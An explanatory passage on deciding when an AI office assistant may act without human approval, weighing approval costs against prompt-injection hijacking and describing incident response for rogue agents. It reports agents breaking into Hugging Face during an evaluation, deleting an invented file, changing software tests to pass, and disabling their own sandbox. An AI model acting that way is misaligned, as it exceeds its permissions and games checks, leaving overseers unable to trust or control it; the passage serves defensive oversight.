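Delaying autonomy also carries risks, especially in computer security. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warns that AI-enabled attacks will grow while autonomous defence struggles to keep up. Unlike attackers, defenders have to avoid breaking things, because their organisation must keep running. The NCSC therefore suggests estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the lowest-risk ones first, often tasks that only advise a person. Chismon also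 says that researchers still need to find ways to prove that a "low risk" action really is low risk.

When an office assistant has to wait for approval, the main loss is employees' time. Suppose each of the 100,000 monthly tasks ends in a message, approving a message takes 30 seconds, and an hour of work costs $40. Approving every message then takes about 833 hours a month and costs about $33,000. If employees catch 80% of the five expected hijackings, they prevent four a month at about $8,300 each. If the assistant reads only one item per task, they prevent 0.08 a month at over $400,000 each. In that case, it is hard to justify approving every message just to prevent hijackings, though employees would also catch ordinary mistakes.

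A better compromise is for the assistant to request approval only for risky messages. If 5% of messages have a new recipient or an attachment, checking them costs about $1,700 a month. Employees would still see an attempt to send a file to a stranger, but they would miss a false statement in a plain reply to a known contact. To make this calculation, a company needs a rough estimate of its own hijacking rate and losses, which it gets from the review.

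### Failures that need no attacker

An assistant that passes every test for hostile text may still not be ready to work alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR (August 2026), which evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

Smaller failures of this kind can occur in ordinary work. Su and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents a file's location and then runs a command to delete it. Jha and colleagues cite research in which leading models that could not pass a software test honestly often changed the test or wrote code that worked only for that test. A classifier for hostile instructions would catch neither problem, because neither involves such instructions. Mitchell and colleagues write that steps that seem safe individually may be harmful in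 combination.

The reviewer therefore needs a second set of tests that contain no malicious text but give the assistant tasks it can't finish within its permissions. She might ask it to send Bob a file that he isn't allowed to read. The assistant should stop and explain. If it copies the contents into an email instead, it has got around the rule without an attacker's help, much as Cursor's agent turned off its own sandbox. The reviewer then shouldn't let it send email on its own, even if every hostile email failed to manipulate it.

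Jha and colleagues recommend repeating security tests whenever the underlying model changes, because an update can make a previously safe process unsafe. Adding a new tool, data source or kind of recipient is an equally good reason to repeat them.

The company also has to be able to take autonomy away. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents involving rogue agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For the sample assistant, preparation would include keeping a record of every message and the text that led to it, and having a way to withdraw the assistant's permission to send emails while still letting it draft them. The developer should test withdrawing that permission before she needs to, with messages already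 in the queue, because an assistant that stops writing new emails may still send those already queued.
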